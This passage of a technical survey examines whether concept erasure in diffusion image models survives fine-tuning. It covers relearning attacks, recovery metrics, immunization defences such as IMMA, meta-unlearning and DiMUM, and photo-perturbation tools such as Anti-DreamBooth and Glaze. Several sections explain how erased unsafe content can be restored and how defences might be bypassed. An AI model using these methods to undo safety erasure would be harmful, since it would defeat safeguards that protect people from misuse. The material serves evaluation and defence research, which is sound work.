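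*Memory Self-Regeneration* (2025) fine-tunes an erased model on images of one part of a concept and tests whether it can generate another part. A harmless version would train on Van Gogh's landscapes and test on portraits. The paper interprets the return of the part missing from the fine-tuning images as recall. But a model fine-tuned with DreamBooth only on pictures of a dog's front can also draw that dog from behind, so a model can fill such gaps from general knowledge. The evidence for recall would be stronger if the same fine-tuning failed to produce the missing part in a model never trained on the concept.

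### Attacks that supply the concept

An attack can add outside information to a model without using outside pictures. Concept Score Relearning explicitly takes its training target from the original model. The same procedure might teach Van Gogh's style to a model that had never learned it, because one network can learn by copying another.

The erased model may also learn better from the original model's predictions than from pictures. In ordinary fine-tuning, the target is the particular noise that the software added to one picture. The original model's prediction approximates the average noise over all the pictures that could have produced the noisy latent under that prompt, so it contains information from all of the original training data. A high success rate under this attack shows that the erased model learns readily from the original, but retained knowledge is only one possible reason.

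Reversed ESD probably also learns from the original model. Liu and Zhang's notation suggests this, although they describe the attack as using noise-prediction signals "within the erased models".

The results for UCE also suggest that the target came from the original model. A UCE-edited model responds to an erased name much as it does to a broader word, and that response could hardly supply a target that restores French horns in nearly every picture. If the target did come from the original model, the recovered fraction of 1.02 against ESD is weak evidence about what the erased model had kept.

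An attack can supply information about the erased concept even if it doesn't change the model's weights. Li and colleagues search for a starting noise that makes the erased model generate the concept. They start the search by converting a reference picture of the concept back into noise, and one of the search's losses pulls the erased model's predictions towards the original model's. A starting latent for a 512 by 512 picture in Stable Diffusion 1.4 contains 16,384 numbers, which can encode a lot about a particular picture. The model might therefore reproduce one parachute without having learned to draw parachutes in general.

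### Calculating the recovered fraction

The recovered fraction corrects a score for whatever erasure had failed to remove. For ESD followed by DreamBooth, Liu and Zhang's averages give

$$\frac{46.98-0.48}{74.88-0.48} = \frac{46.50}{74.40} \approx 0.63$$

and for UCE followed by reversed ESD they give

$$\frac{48.80-11.24}{74.88-11.24} = \frac{37.56}{63.64} \approx 0.59$$

The paper's text gives 59.03% as the average accuracy in this case, but that figure is probably the recovered fraction from the second calculation. The fraction comes to exactly 59.03% when calculated from unrounded averages.

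The fraction becomes unreliable when erasure had little effect. For golf balls, which UCE barely erased and the DreamBooth attack made rarer still, the result is

$$\frac{15.00-68.50}{93.25-68.50} \approx -2.16$$

The attack may have damaged the model's ability to draw golf balls, or DreamBooth may have linked the pictures to its new word while the test prompts used the name "golf ball". In either case, −2.16 is not a meaningful amount of recovery.

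One such value can distort a comparison. For UCE with DreamBooth, the average of the ten objects' fractions is 0.59, but leaving out golf balls raises it to 0.90. Calculating a single fraction from the average scores gives 0.74. The cassette player causes the opposite problem because the classifier recognised it in only 6.75% of the original model's pictures, so a rise from zero to 9.00% counts as a recovered fraction of 1.33. Researchers should publish all three scores for every concept and set in advance the minimum drop from erasure for which they will calculate a fraction.

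### What the detectors count

Suppose a concept really appears in a share $p$ of the pictures. A detector finds it in a share $u$ of the pictures that show it, and reports it by mistake in a share $v$ of those that don't. The measured score is

$$q = up + v(1-p) = v + (u-v)p$$

With $u=0.9$ and $v=0.1$, a model that never draws the concept scores 10%, and one that always draws it scores 90%. The recovered fraction cancels these errors:

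$$\frac{q_{\text{attack}}-q_{\text{erased}}}{q_{\text{original}}-q_{\text{erased}}} = \frac{p_{\text{attack}}-p_{\text{erased}}}{p_{\text{original}}-p_{\text{erased}}}$$

This works only if the detector makes errors at the same rates on all three models' pictures. Erasure and attacks can both distort pictures, so the rates may well differ. Li and colleagues warn that an attack can score highly by fooling the detector, and they also require its pictures to match the prompt. They check this with CLIP, which can make mistakes too.

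The decision threshold can change the result considerably. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) counts an object as erased if it is not a classifier's top prediction or, under a stricter rule, not among its top five. The lowest erasure rate among the existing methods tested was 95.5% under the first rule and 88.9% under the second, so the worst apparent failure rate rises from 4.5% to 11.1%. The top-five rule catches more faint traces of the concept but also produces more false alarms. The ResNet-50 classifier that Liu and Zhang used can also miss objects, which may be why the original model scored so badly on cassette players.

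The celebrity detector used in *Unstable Unlearning* recognises more than 99% of the original model's portraits, but this figure gives only $u$. Some indirect evidence about $v$ comes from the model edited with UCE. The detector identified the erased celebrities in only 0.1% of that model's pictures, so it seldom raises false alarms on the kind of people the edited model draws.

Results from detectors of unsafe content depend more on definitions. Tae and colleagues used NudeNet, which labels several kinds of exposed skin. Concept Score Relearning averaged 50.47% on FLUX with a strict set of labels and 68.01% with a broader set. On Stable Diffusion, it averaged 40.29% and 54.91%, respectively.

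*Unstable Unlearning* used another classifier, Q16, both to choose prompts and to score the results. A prompt can pass the selection because Q16 raises false alarms on it, and the same false alarms then count as failures of erasure.

CLIP similarity usually varies within a narrow range. In *SPEED* (2025), Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored between 26.62 and 28.51 (similarity multiplied by 100) on five cartoon characters. Erasing Snoopy with Ablating Concepts lowered Snoopy's score only from 28.51 to 25.44. Mickey Mouse scored 26.62 without any erasure, so no single threshold would work well for every character.

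The style scores that Liu and Zhang report for DreamBooth are hard to reconcile with this range. Caravaggio scores 0.226 in the original model, 0.099 after ESD and 0.971 after the attack, which would be a recovered fraction of 6.9. A similarity of 0.971 would be more plausible between two pictures than between a picture and a description. The original model's Picasso score also differs between tables, at 0.296 in the ESD table and 0.249 in the UCE table. The UCE table prints averages of 0.245 for the original scores and 0.115 for the erased scores, but the listed scores average 0.211 and 0.100. These results don't reliably measure how much of each style returned.

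Small samples add more uncertainty. If erasure fails for one starting noise in a hundred, a test with 50 pictures has a 61% chance of showing no failures. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* reports that ordinary prompts can trigger such failures, because erasure training does not generalise to all starting noises. When Tae and colleagues erased Van Gogh's style from FLUX with ESD, they found no successes on 50 prompts, but the true rate could still be as high as about 6% at 95% confidence. On Stable Diffusion, their attack scored 36% and ReFLUX 38% in the corresponding test, a difference of one picture.

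### More than one budget

Testing after a single fixed amount of fine-tuning can rank erased models wrongly. Suppose one model reaches a recovered fraction of 0.6 after 50 steps and stays there, while another reaches 0.05 after 50 steps and 0.95 after 500. A test that stops at 50 steps would rank the second model as safer, even though its recovered fraction is higher by step 500.

A curve over training steps shows both results. Researchers also need to vary the number of images, since an attacker may have plenty of computing power but only a handful of images. Training too long on a few images can make the model worse, so they should report the highest point on the curve as well as the last. A convenient summary is the smallest budget that brings the recovered fraction to 0.5. Plotting a matched control on the same axes, as *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*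 does, shows how much faster the erased concept returns at each step compared with the control.

A flat recovery curve may only mean that the attack was weak. On FLUX, ConceptPrune looked safe under ReFLUX but failed under Concept Score Relearning. Anyone proposing a defence should therefore look for an attack that exploits how that defence works, varying the objective, trainable weights, learning rate and captions. They should tune the attack on one set of concepts and run the final test on another, so that they don't pick a setting that happened to succeed once.

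Li and colleagues define a model's measured risk as the highest score $A_\pi(\theta)$ that any attack $\pi$ in a chosen set $\mathcal{A}$ achieves:

$$R(\theta;\mathcal{A}) = \max_{\pi\in\mathcal{A}} A_\pi(\theta)$$

A recovery test should include generating pictures from the erased model without any attack, because some attacks do worse than this baseline. The result also depends on which attacks the researchers include, and the five that Li and colleagues chose do not include fine-tuning.

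### A minimum test

A credible test of whether erasure survives fine-tuning should include at least these steps:

1. Generate pictures with the original and erased models using the same prompts and several starting noises for each. Confirm that erasure worked and that the erased model still draws other things well.
2. Fine-tune the erased model on pictures of the concept in one experiment and on pictures without it in another. Report attacks that use the original model separately.
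3. Run the same fine-tuning on a comparable model trained without the concept. If that is too expensive, teach the erased model an invented concept of similar difficulty and use a smaller model for the full control.
4. Measure recovery at several numbers of steps and pictures, repeating the training with different random seeds.
5. Tune the attacks against the particular defence and report the strongest result at each budget.
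6. Check a sample of pictures from every model by eye, without knowing which model made them, and use it to estimate the detector's errors.

The second part of step 1 matters because, as *Unstable Unlearning* points out, a model that produced only random noise would otherwise pass perfectly. Testers can do most of this work with golf balls and painters' styles, which lets them avoid content they may not be allowed to generate.

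Current erasure benchmarks mostly test attacks through a model's inputs. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025) tests seven erasure methods with textual inversion, a prompt attack, inpainting and diffusion completion. Inpainting fills in a missing part of a picture, and diffusion completion finishes a partly denoised one. The paper reports CLIP scores and classifier accuracy, with standard deviations across runs, which is useful for steps 1 and 6. But these tests leave the weights unchanged, and inpainting and diffusion completion start from existing picture content that may supply part of the concept. M-ErasureBench, according to Li and colleagues, combines text prompts, learned embeddings and latents recovered from pictures, so it doesn't cover fine-tuning either.

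Aladawi and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that researchers had largely left untested whether erasure withstands harmless fine-tuning. Individual studies cover parts of the protocol. *Unstable Unlearning* repeats its tests with three random seeds and varies the fine-tuning budget in some of them, while Tae and colleagues include blinded human ratings. The retrained control that Dehghani and colleagues used for classifiers would be the most useful addition for determining whether an image model had kept the concept or relearned it.

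## Erasure and immunization designed to survive fine-tuning

Ordinary erasure training stops once the model no longer depicts a concept, even if further training could restore it. Some researchers have therefore added simulated attacks to the developer's training procedure. The developer fine-tunes the model on the concept as an attacker would, changes the weights to make that fine-tuning less effective, and repeats both steps many times before releasing the model.

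### Training against a simulated attacker

Suppose an attacker starts from the released weights $\theta$ and takes $k$ training steps of size $h$ on pictures of a concept $c$, with the ordinary noise-prediction loss $L_c$:

$$\theta^{(0)} = \theta, \qquad \theta^{(j+1)} = \theta^{(j)} - h\,\nabla L_c(\theta^{(j)})$$

The developer looks for the starting weights that solve

$$\min_{\theta}\; L_{\text{retain}}(\theta) - \lambda\, L_c(\theta^{(k)})$$

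This is a two-level optimization. At the inner level, the attacker lowers $L_c$. At the outer level, the developer looks for weights from which $L_c$ stays high after the attack, while the retention term keeps the rest of the model working. The idea comes from meta-learning, which looks for starting weights that let a network learn new tasks quickly, but here the developer wants weights that make $L_c$ hard to lower.

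To improve $\theta$, the developer has to know how a small change in it would alter the attacker's final weights. Differentiating the steps above gives

$$\frac{d\theta^{(k)}}{d\theta} = (I - hH_{k-1})\cdots(I - hH_1)(I - hH_0)$$

where $H_j$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $L_c$ at step $j$. For the 860 million weights in Stable Diffusion's U-Net, each of these matrices would have about $7 \times 10^{17}$ entries. Software can multiply by them without writing them out, but it has to store or recompute the intermediate results of every simulated step, and start again whenever $\theta$ changes. A thousand updates against a 100-step attack would need 100,000 simulated training steps, before counting the derivatives. Designers therefore shorten the attack, often to a single step.

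A defence that works against a short attack may only slow down a longer one. Suppose it flattens the loss so that each step covers only 1% of the remaining distance to weights that let the model depict the concept. The attacker covers about 10% of the distance in ten steps, but 95% in 300. If the steps are ten times as large, about 30 of them cover the same 95%.

The simulation also assumes a particular kind of attack. A real attacker might train different layers, learn a new word, take targets from the original model, or repair the model on ordinary pictures before teaching it the concept. *Patronus* (2025) addresses part of this problem by averaging over a set $\Phi$ of fine-tuning strategies:

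$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{q,\,\phi\sim\Phi}\left[S(q, \phi(\theta))\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{q'}\left[\max\{0,\; S(q', \theta_0) - S(q', \theta)\}\right] < \varepsilon$$

The score $S$ should be low for unwanted prompts $q$ after each strategy $\phi$. For harmless prompts $q'$, it should not fall far below the original model's score. The set $\Phi$ includes the strategy of prompting the model without changing its weights. An attacker needs only one strategy that works very well, and a good average over $\Phi$ can hide it.

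The title of *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* (2026) rejects immunization as a dependable safeguard. The more favourable figures below all come from the researchers who designed the defences and chose the attacks used to test them.

### IMMA makes the model a poor starting point

Zheng and Yeh (2023), in *IMMA*, applied the two-level idea to both erased concepts and personalization. They solve

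$$\max_{\theta \in \mathcal{S}}\; L_A(x_I, c;\, \theta, \phi^*) \quad \text{where} \quad \phi^* = \arg\min_{\phi}\; L_A(x_A, c;\, \theta, \phi)$$

$L_A$ is the loss of the fine-tuning method, and $\phi$ is whatever that method trains, such as a word vector, an adapter or the model's weights. The developer and the attacker draw separate samples, $x_I$ and $x_A$, from a collection of pictures of the concept. The set $\mathcal{S}$ restricts the developer's changes to the cross-attention layers.

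IMMA alternates one attack step with one opposing step, because running the attack to completion in every round would take too much compute. Each attack step starts from the parameters the previous one reached. If both sides train some of the same weights, IMMA copies the attacker's values into the model before the opposing step. When Zheng and Yeh removed either feature, the model learned the concept under attack. They also tried raising the loss without simulating an attacker. After they protected a wooden pot this way, DreamBooth produced poor pictures of an unrelated purse.

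The relearning test used ESD to erase a different kind of object from each of ten copies of Stable Diffusion 1.4, then trained a LoRA adapter for each copy to restore the erased object. The table gives average classifier accuracies.

| What the classifier had to recognise | Without IMMA | With IMMA |
|---|---|---|
| The erased object, after the LoRA attack | 45.5% | 2.2% |
| The nine other objects, with no attack | 70.6% | 49.3% |

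IMMA almost completely stopped this attack but badly damaged the released model. Protecting against garbage trucks cut recognition of other objects from 63.8% to 25.5%. Zheng and Yeh acknowledge this damage as a limitation. IMMA's objective has no term for retaining other concepts, and confining the changes to the cross-attention layers was evidently not enough to protect them.

The accuracy figures come from an attack that trained on its pictures for only three passes. Zheng and Yeh also tracked, over 20 passes, how closely the generated pictures resembled pictures of the target. For painters' styles, the gap between protected and unprotected models stayed steady. This is better evidence than a single early measurement, but 20 passes through 20 pictures is still a small amount of training. The attacker also used LoRA, the same method the developer had simulated.

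The personalization tests of IMMA used ten real subjects, including a car, a castle and a houseplant, with four to six photographs of each. The next table shows how much IMMA reduced the DINO similarity between generated pictures and the photographs.

| Attack | What the attacker trains | Average reduction in similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Textual inversion | One word vector | 36.6% |
| DreamBooth with LoRA | Adapters on cross-attention layers | 27.7% |
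| DreamBooth | All the denoiser's weights | 12.0% |

IMMA helped least when the attacker could change the most weights. When the attacker used the full version of DreamBooth, IMMA made pictures of the chair and the lighthouse resemble the photographs more. Zheng and Yeh point out that DreamBooth had failed to learn these two subjects even on the unprotected model. In a user study, all 30 participants judged the unprotected pictures closer to the photographs, but they only had to pick the closer of two pictures, so their choices don't show whether the protected ones were unrecognisable.

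Zheng and Yeh also attacked models immunized against DreamBooth with textual inversion, and vice versa. Both defences held in the sample pictures, but the paper gives no scores for these cases.

Zheng and Yeh measured only indirectly how much IMMA worsens personalization for harmless subjects. They compared how much IMMA changed personalized pictures of the target with how much it changed personalized pictures of other subjects. The other subjects changed less in every case, but this comparison could look good even if IMMA had made all of them worse. The evidence therefore doesn't fully support the claim that IMMA leaves other personalization unharmed.

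Immunizing against one concept took about six minutes on a data-centre GPU, and Zheng and Yeh protected three concepts by running the procedure three times. They warn that repeated runs may do more damage to other concepts. *GIFT* (2025), a later immunization method, is explicitly designed to retain safe concepts.

A more basic difficulty is that the developer needs pictures of the concept before releasing the model. Zheng and Yeh show examples in which IMMA prevents DreamBooth with LoRA from learning well-known people's faces, but a developer can't do the same for a stranger whose photographs it doesn't have. Private people would have to send in photographs in advance, and each addition could make the model worse for everyone. This is a serious gap in current immunization, because erasure can't protect people whom the model never learned to depict either.

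### Meta-unlearning ties harmless knowledge to the erased concept

A year after IMMA, Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models*, tried to make relearning damage the model. They combine an existing erasure method with a second loss, which they calculate after a simulated attack. Let $g_c$ be the gradient of the ordinary loss on pictures of the erased concept, and let $g_r$ be its gradient on retained pictures. One attack step of size $\tau$ gives $\theta' = \theta - \tau g_c$, and the second loss is

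$$L_{\text{meta}} = -L_c(\theta') - \zeta\left[L_r(\theta') - L_r(\theta)\right]$$

The first term rewards a high loss on the erased concept after the attack. The second rewards an increase in the loss on harmless pictures, with $\zeta$ setting its strength. For a small step, this is approximately

$$L_{\text{meta}} \approx -L_c(\theta) + \tau\lVert g_c\rVert^2 + \tau\zeta\, g_c^{\top}g_r$$

Minimising the middle term makes the attacker's gradient small, which slows relearning. Minimising the last term makes the two gradients point in opposing directions, so a step towards the erased concept is also a step away from harmless ones. For example, if a developer has erased Snoopy, training the model on pictures of Snoopy should also make it lose the ability to draw related things.

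Gao and colleagues tested this with six versions of erasure on Stable Diffusion 1.4: three variants of ESD, plus SDD, UCE and RECE, which repeats UCE on new word vectors that still produce the erased concept. The attack used pictures from FLUX.1 and the defence had trained on pictures from Stable Diffusion, so the attacker's data differed from the developer's. The table gives the nudity score, which is the percentage of pictures that a detector flagged, averaged over the six versions.

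| Fine-tuning steps | Erased concept, without defence | Erased concept, with defence | Unrelated pictures, without defence | Unrelated pictures, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6% | 0.9% | 6.6% | 0.9% |
| 50 | 27.3% | 11.0% | 12.3% | 3.3% |
| 100 | 39.7% | 23.7% | 14.4% | 4.5% |
| 200 | 41.7% | 29.5% | 14.4% | 5.0% |
| 300 | 39.6% | 28.9% | 14.8% | 5.0% |

The defence works best early in the attack. The defended models took between 100 and 200 steps to reach the level that the undefended ones reached in 50, so the defence added at most about 150 training steps, which take only minutes. The original model scored 97.18%, and the recovered fraction after 300 steps was 0.36 without the defence and 0.29 with it. On a second, less varied set of attack pictures, the defended models' average was still rising when the attack ended, from 23.6% at 200 steps to 32.3% at 300.

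The results for unrelated pictures are more encouraging. The average score was about 5% with the defence and nearly 15% without it. The defended models started lower, which explains some of the difference, but their scores also rose less. Meta-unlearning may therefore be more useful for preventing the accidental return of an erased concept than for stopping an attacker.

Before any attack, the defence did little harm to image quality. FID changed by −2.84 to +1.61, depending on the erasure method. To test legitimate fine-tuning, Gao and colleagues trained the models for 100 steps on subjects such as dogs, trees and houses, and saw no damage in the sample pictures. They report no quality scores after this training, so they could have missed a moderate loss.

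They also tested the defence with Snoopy, SpongeBob and two painters' styles on SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion. After 100 steps, the ordinary erased models depicted these concepts again and the defended ones did not. The evidence is a set of sample pictures, so we can't tell how often the defence failed.

Continued hostile fine-tuning could repair some of the intended damage. After one step, a defended model produced no human features when prompted for a woman. Over the next eleven steps, its images improved but were still poor.

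An attacker who knows about the defence could also mix ordinary pictures into the training data. The step then follows $g_c + m g_r$, where $m$ sets the weight of the ordinary pictures, and the two losses change by approximately

$$\Delta L_c \approx -h\left(\lVert g_c\rVert^2 + m\,g_c^{\top}g_r\right), \qquad \Delta L_r \approx -h\left(g_c^{\top}g_r + m\lVert g_r\rVert^2\right)$$

Suppose both gradients have length 1 and the defence has made their inner product −0.5. Training only on Snoopy then raises the loss on harmless pictures by $0.5h$. At $m=1$, both losses fall by $0.5h$. Some $m$ lowers both losses unless the gradients point in exactly opposite directions, so to a first approximation the attacker can avoid the damage. DreamBooth's prior-preservation term already adds ordinary pictures in this way. Gao and colleagues did not test such a mixture or report attacks with LoRA or textual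 inversion.

Changing the optimizer made almost no difference to the score, but every attack used the same learning rate. An attacker would normally try several learning rates, especially against a defence that works partly by shrinking the gradient.

Simulating a longer attack made the defence weaker. For one variant of ESD, the nudity score after fine-tuning was 26.76% with one simulated step, 28.17% with three and 32.39% with five. Under the two-level argument, a longer simulation should have made the defence stronger, and Gao and colleagues don't explain why it didn't. The result casts some doubt on the hope that developers can make a defence durable just by using more compute.

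### ResAlign prepares for ordinary users

In *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) consider legitimate personalization of models. They found that leading safety-driven unlearning methods largely lost their effect even after fine-tuning on entirely harmless data. Their method, ResAlign, aims to keep harmful behaviour from returning after such training.

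ResAlign treats the user's fine-tuning as an implicit optimization problem, using a device called the Moreau envelope. In its standard form, the fine-tuned weights are

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta'}\left[L_{\text{FT}}(\theta') + \frac{1}{2\gamma}\lVert \theta' - \theta\rVert^2\right]$$

The first term is the user's training loss. The second penalizes moving away from the released weights $\theta$, as a limited amount of fine-tuning would. At the solution the gradient is zero, which gives

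$$\theta^* = \theta - \gamma\,\nabla L_{\text{FT}}(\theta^*), \qquad \frac{d\theta^*}{d\theta} = (I + \gamma H)^{-1}$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives at $\theta^*$. The developer can therefore find how the end of fine-tuning depends on its start without differentiating through every step in between. The inverse is still too large to write out for an image model, so in practice software has to approximate it.

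This formulation suits the accidental case fairly well, because someone who trains a small adapter on pictures of their dog will usually stay near the released weights. A determined attacker is free to move further away. A larger $\gamma$ lets the simulated user move further too, but the developer still has to guess how far a real user will go and what data they will train on.

### DiMUM trains on replacement pictures

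Yuan and colleagues proposed DiMUM in December 2025 without simulating an attacker. They attribute the return of erased concepts to forgetting losses that never settle, so they replace forgetting with ordinary learning. To erase Van Gogh's style, DiMUM pairs captions that ask for Van Gogh with pictures in another style, such as Abstractionism. It then minimises

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x_0,c)\in D_r}\left[\lVert e - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)\rVert^2\right] + b\,\mathbb{E}_{(x_0,c)\in D_u'}\left[\lVert e - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)\rVert^2\right]$$

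The set $D_r$ contains retained pictures with their own captions, $D_u'$ contains the mismatched pairs, and $z_t$ is a noisy latent of the picture $x_0$. Both terms use the loss that originally trained the model, so training can settle at a minimum of the combined objective.

SalUn also uses mismatched labels, but it attaches them to Van Gogh pictures. When there is little noise, the brushstrokes are still visible, so the target fits the picture poorly. DiMUM instead gives the model a noisy Abstractionist picture, which always matches the target.

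Yuan and colleagues tested it against DiMRA, their attack, which fine-tunes the model on pictures that don't contain the erased concept. The table shows the highest share of pictures that a classifier placed in Van Gogh's style at any point during the attack, and the FID on the retained styles before the attack.

| Erasure steps | DiMUM: Van Gogh after attack | SalUn: Van Gogh after attack | DiMUM: FID | SalUn: FID |
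|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 17% | 78% | 42.71 | 43.08 |
| 2,000 | 2% | 39% | 40.93 | 41.05 |
| 5,000 | 1% | 9% | 48.07 | 41.00 |

At 2,000 steps, DiMUM showed strong resistance with no loss of image quality compared with SalUn. At 5,000 steps, its images were worse than SalUn's, which Yuan and colleagues attribute to training that had not yet converged.

On the small model that generates ten classes of object, 20,000 steps of DiMUM were less effective. When the attacker had the developer's retained images, the five erased classes returned in 13.9% of pictures on average, compared with 51.3% for SalUn. Cats returned in 25.2%. After 40,000 steps of DiMUM, the three classes hardest to keep erased (birds, cats and deer) stayed below 6%. More training therefore strengthens the defence, but the developer may need many steps.

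The attack in the Van Gogh test ran for 10,000 steps, far more than the attacks on meta-unlearning. But the attacker had no pictures of the erased style, which is a severe restriction because anyone can find such pictures online.

DiMUM's theory explains resistance only to this restricted attack. Weights that minimize the loss on the retained pictures usually don't minimize it on a Van Gogh picture captioned "Van Gogh", because DiMUM has trained the model to produce Abstractionism for that caption. Fine-tuning on such pictures would start reducing the error immediately. An attacker could also avoid the retrained caption by using a new word, as in concept inversion or DreamBooth. Yuan and colleagues don't report testing either attack.

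They also don't measure how well people can personalize a model after DiMUM. I expect it to interfere less than the other defences, since it doesn't try to make any kind of learning difficult. For the same reason, I expect it to do little against someone who has pictures of the concept.

### Would leaving the concept out work better?

Fine-tuning on unrelated pictures should not teach a model a concept it never saw, but it may restore a concept that was erased. This problem also affects image classifiers. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) made image classifiers unlearn particular training examples, which reduced accuracy on those examples to about 50%. Fine-tuning on only the remaining examples raised it to nearly 100%. As a remedy, they propose regularizing the weights directly.

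Personalization can quickly teach a model a narrow subject that was missing from its training data, so filtering that data offers almost no protection for one person's face or one distinctive object.

Filtering might offer more protection for a broad category, because a few photographs can't supply all the variety that a model would otherwise have learned. The evidence for this is thin. Stability AI fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.0 into 2.1 to improve the product, so that work doesn't show how much effort an attacker would need. Zheng and Yeh, Gao and colleagues, and Yuan and colleagues did not also attack a filtered model, so their results can't show whether a defended model resists longer than one that never learned the concept.

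A developer could also filter the training data and then immunize the model. Zheng and Yeh's personalization tests come closest to this combination, because the model had presumably never seen the subjects. With full DreamBooth, immunization reduced the likeness to the subjects by an average of 12%, which is well short of preventing the model from learning them.

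## Altering photographs so that models learn from them badly

A private person can't change a released model, but they can alter their pictures before posting them. Researchers have built software that slightly changes a picture's pixels so that a model fine-tuned on the picture learns the wrong thing. Artists can use the same approach to protect their style.

### Making the training go wrong

Le, Phung and colleagues (2023), in *Anti-DreamBooth*, set out to protect faces from DreamBooth, which fine-tunes the model on a few photographs. Let $x_i$ be the original photographs and $\delta_i$ the changes to their pixels. The defender wants to solve

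$$\max_{\delta_1,\ldots,\delta_n}\; \sum_i L(\theta^*, x_i) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta}\sum_i L_{\text{DB}}(\theta,\, x_i+\delta_i)$$

with no pixel value changing by more than a limit $\eta$. Here $L$ is the ordinary noise-prediction error and $L_{\text{DB}}$ is the DreamBooth loss. Whoever fine-tunes the model picks the weights $\theta^*$ that best fit the altered photographs, and the defender picks the alterations that make those weights as bad as possible at predicting noise in the real ones. Immunization has the same two-level form, but there the defender changes the model.

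Anti-DreamBooth finds an approximate solution with a stand-in for the attacker's model. In each round, it fine-tunes a temporary copy of the stand-in on clean photographs and changes the pixels to raise that copy's error. It then trains the stand-in itself on the altered photographs. The pixel update is

$$x' \leftarrow \text{clip}\left(x' + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_{x'}L)\right)$$

Every colour value moves up or down by the same small amount $\alpha$, in whichever direction raises the error, and clipping then brings any value that has passed the limit back to the limit.

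Le and colleagues tested this on 50 people from each of two public collections of face photographs, VGGFace2 and CelebA-HQ. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on four protected photographs of each person and generated 30 pictures per prompt. On VGGFace2, protection raised the share of pictures with no detectable face from 7% to 63%. When a recognition network compared the remaining faces with the person's real photographs, the average identity match fell from 0.63 to 0.33. Protection was weaker on CelebA-HQ, where the match fell from 0.68 to 0.50.

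Forty people also looked at six generated pictures of each VGGFace2 subject. On average, they recognised the right person in 3.70 of the six without protection and 1.16 with it, so the defence reduced the likeness but did not eliminate it.

The protection depends heavily on the limit on pixel changes. At a fifth of the default limit, the identity match was still 0.58, close to the unprotected score. At three times the default, the match dropped to 0.15, but the changes were easier to see.

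### Glaze gives the model a decoy style

Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023), in *Glaze*, protect an artist's style instead of a face, and they don't maximise the training error. Their software first makes a copy of the artwork, $x_T$, with the same content in a different style. It then looks for a small change that makes the original resemble this copy to an image encoder $\Phi$:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \lVert \Phi(x+\delta) - \Phi(x_T)\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x,\, x+\delta) < p$$

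The function $d$ estimates how visible the change is to a person, and $p$ is the most visible change the artist will accept. Because the two pictures share their content, the change mostly affects style. A charcoal portrait still looks like charcoal to a viewer, but a model trained on it may learn a style closer to abstract painting.

Shan and colleagues tested the protection on 26 to 34 unpublished pieces from each of four working artists and on the work of 195 historical painters. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on each artist's work and asked other artists to compare a selection of the imitations with the originals. For the working artists, these raters judged the protection successful in 94.3% of ratings, compared with 4.6% when the training pictures were unprotected. More than 92% of the 1,156 artists surveyed said they would post pictures with changes of this size.

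Ratings were nearly as high for the historical painters, at 93.3%. Yet the Glaze team now warns on its website that the tool has little or no effect for styles the base model already knows, such as Van Gogh's. The two claims are compatible, because someone who wants Van Gogh's style can name him in a prompt without fine-tuning on a protected picture.

### Newer defences for faces

*An h-Space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-Shot Personalization* (Xu, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence that focuses on the middle block of Stable Diffusion's U-Net. This block holds the network's most abstract features, and earlier research found that shifting them can change meaningful things such as a person's facial appearance. The defence changes only the photograph's pixels, but while computing the change, it trains the middle block and keeps the rest of the network frozen.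 A smaller version trains only the block's key and value matrices, which connect the prompt to the picture and hold 5.24 million weights, less than 1% of the U-Net's total.

Xu and colleagues allowed each colour value to change by at most 4 of 255 levels. They tested ten people and ten painters, with 20 pictures each. After DreamBooth training with LoRA, the smaller version reduced the identity match from 0.69 to 0.51, compared with 0.55 for the best earlier method. A detector still found a face in 90% of the generated pictures. The effect is modest, though the small pixel limit makes the task harder.

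DLADiff, by Jia and colleagues, alters photographs in two layers, one against fine-tuning and one against systems that need only a single reference photograph. For the first layer, they fine-tune a model on clean photographs of the person to find the facial regions it associates with that identity, such as the eyes, nose and mouth. The software then alters the pixels to disrupt attention to these regions and, like Anti-DreamBooth, to raise the noise-prediction error. The second layer changes the picture so that several face-recognition networks no longer match it to the original.

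The table gives identity matches from Jia and colleagues' tests, so lower is better for the person in the photographs. "New wording" means the pictures were generated with a different prompt from the one used to compute the protection.

| How the learner used the photographs | No protection | Anti-DreamBooth | DLADiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamBooth, CelebA-HQ | 0.580 | 0.452 | 0.096 |
| DreamBooth, CelebA-HQ, new wording | 0.364 | 0.328 | 0.264 |
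| DreamBooth, VGGFace2 | 0.521 | 0.300 | 0.263 |
| DreamBooth, VGGFace2, new wording | 0.397 | 0.265 | 0.310 |
| LoRA | 0.433 | 0.280 | 0.199 |
| One photograph, first portrait system, CelebA-HQ | Not reported | 0.409 | 0.039 |
| One photograph, second portrait system, CelebA-HQ | Not reported | 0.612 | 0.049 |

DLADiff's best result against fine-tuning, a match score of 0.096, depends heavily on the prompt. With a differently worded prompt, the score rises to 0.264 and the older Anti-DreamBooth does better on VGGFace2.

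The single-photograph results are much stronger. Anti-DreamBooth, three other defences against fine-tuning, and DLADiff without its second layer all scored about the same, so protection against fine-tuning seems to do nothing against the two single-photograph systems tested. But Jia and colleagues don't say whether they computed the second layer using the face-recognition networks inside those systems. If they did, the near-zero scores may not carry over to a system with a different network.

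DLADiff also has looser limits than Xu and colleagues' method, at 7 levels for the first layer and 11 for the second, so the changes to the face could total 18 levels. The two sets of scores therefore aren't directly comparable.

### Compression and unprotected photographs

Websites often compress uploaded pictures, so protection has to survive ordinary processing as well as deliberate attempts to remove it. The next table shows how Anti-DreamBooth's protection on VGGFace2 changed when Le and colleagues processed the photographs or replaced some of them with clean ones.

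| The four training photographs | Identity match | Pictures with no detectable face |
|---|---|---|
| All protected | 0.33 | 63% |
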